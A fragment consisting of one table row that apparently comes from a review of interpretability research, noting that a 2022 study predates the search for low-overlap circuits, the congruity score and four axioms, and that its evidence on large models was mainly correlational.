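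| **Tests not run** | The 2022 study predates the search for low-overlap circuits, the congruity score and the four axioms, so it used none of them. Its evidence about large models was mainly correlational. |
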